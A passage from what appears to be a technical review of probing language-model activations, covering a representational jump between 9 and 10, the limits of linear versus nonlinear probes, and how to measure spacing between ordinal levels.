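| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.087 | 0.476 | 0.012 | 27% |

The prediction with a jump did better than the smooth one at each of these layers in all six models, but worse at 15. The step from 9 to 10 was 1.4 to 2.3 times as long as the average step between neighbours. Temperatures showed no jump between "cold" and "hot", although that boundary is vague.

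The numbers from 70 to 130 differ by less than a factor of two, so the smooth prediction was weaker at 100 (its best correlations were 0.14 to 0.44) than at 10 (0.60 to 0.93). This left more room for improvement at 100, so the larger gains there do not mean that the jump is larger.

The jump at 10 could occur because the scale itself stretches there or because the activations record magnitude and written form separately. If one direction holds log x and a perpendicular one holds the number of digits, the distance between 9 and 10 is unusually long, but a probe reading the first direction would find no stretch.

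Several findings suggest that models represent a number's written form separately from its size. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?* (Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2025), six models rated the similarity of pairs of numbers from 0 to 999. Log distance alone explained 61% of the variance in their ratings, and adding edit distance, the number of characters changed, added or deleted, raised this to 73%. Edit distance also predicts Cacioli's results well. Going from 9 to 10 takes two edits and from 99 to 100 takes three, but any two numbers from 11 to 19 are one edit apart, so edit distance predicts no effect at 15. A better control would be 30, because going from 29 to 30 changes two characters but not the number of digits. Marjieh and colleagues also read both distances from Llama-3.1-8B with separate linear probes, although the probes' outputs overlapped.

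The number of tokens does not explain the jump. Llama-3 represents both "9" and "10" as single tokens and still shows it, and at 100 its gain is larger than those of three models that split numbers into more tokens. Cacioli attributes the jump to a discontinuity in the input format, but Llama-3's input is one token on either side of the boundary, so the model must have learned from text that "10" belongs with the two-digit numbers.

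The jump may also have little effect on how the model compares numbers. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, pushing activations along the direction that separates one-digit from two-digit numbers changed the model's confidence in its comparisons by 0.62 at layer 5 but by 0.02 at layer 16, where the jump was clear. A researcher could test whether the scale itself stretches at 10 by writing the numbers as 04 to 20, which keeps the digit count constant, and checking whether a magnitude probe still shows a longer step there.

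### What a nonlinear probe adds

A linear probe can perform well even when the encoding is curved, as the arcs show. On the half circle, even a perfect nonlinear probe could improve R² by only 0.0145, less than the differences that overfitting alone can produce. This matters because researchers often judge the form of an encoding by comparing linear and nonlinear probes. *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) states the usual rule that a good linear probe suggests a linear encoding, while a large gap in favour of the nonlinear probe suggests a nonlinear one. The arcs contradict the first part of that rule. When nonlinear probes do no better, as with political position, or only slightly better, as with learner proficiency, the result supports a linear read-out but does not determine the shape of the path.

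If a nonlinear probe clearly outperforms a linear one, as on the full circle, the activations contain information that the linear probe misses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* reports this for sentence structure, which a nonlinear probe recovered more accurately in several languages. But the nonlinear probe may also have computed the target itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) warns that a probe flexible enough to fit any function can succeed because of that flexibility.

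*Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) took activations from models of molecules and materials and removed everything that a linear model could predict from chemical composition. It then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends only on composition, from what was left. Ridge regression had an R² of about zero, but boosted decision trees reached 0.68 to 0.95 by reconstructing composition from nonlinear traces. A nonlinear probe might likewise recover the countries from Barenholtz's activations after the country labels are removed.

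The random-label control gives a partial check. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019), linear and similarly simple probes had the largest gap between accuracy on real labels and accuracy on random ones, though nonlinear probes were still the most accurate at finding grammatical links between words. *Probing Classifiers* (2021), a review, describes a lasting disagreement between researchers who want the most powerful probe, because it gives the best estimate of the information present, and those who want to weigh accuracy against complexity.

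Predicting the activations from the quantity, rather than the quantity from the activations, tests shape more directly. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) argues that a probe's accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient for a linear representation, and measures how much of the activations' variance the probed properties account for. In the pretrained networks it tested, that share was at most about half of what a linear encoding could reach. Within one family, the properties could be predicted better from larger networks' activations but accounted for a smaller share of the variance. For a single quantity, the researcher can predict the average activation at each value, first from the quantity alone and then from smooth functions of it. On the half circle, the quantity alone explains 83% of the variance and the smooth functions explain all of it, a much larger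 gap than the one between the two kinds of probe.

### Why thresholds do not show spacing

An ordinal probe's thresholds are an unreliable guide to the spacing of levels in activation space, because they lie along the read-out direction, and equal steps on a curved path can look unequal along that direction. For example, if five star levels lie at equal steps along a half circle of radius 1, each level is 0.77 from its neighbours in activation space. Along the best read-out direction, the levels sit at −1, −0.71, 0, 0.71 and 1. With a little noise, equal at every level, the thresholds would fall near −0.85, −0.35, 0.35 and 0.85. Two and four stars would then seem to cover narrower ranges than three stars, although the steps are equal. Unequal steps on a differently shaped path could also produce evenly spaced thresholds.

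A researcher can measure spacing by computing the average activation for each level and the distances between neighbouring averages. Random variation makes these distances too long, especially for rare levels. To correct for this, she can split the reviews in half, compute the difference between two levels' averages in each half, and take the dot product of the two differences. The random parts are independent and cancel on average, which leaves the squared distance. This distance still includes any other differences between the levels. If five-star reviews are much shorter than four-star ones, the step between them will look long for the same reason that the step from 9 to 10 does.
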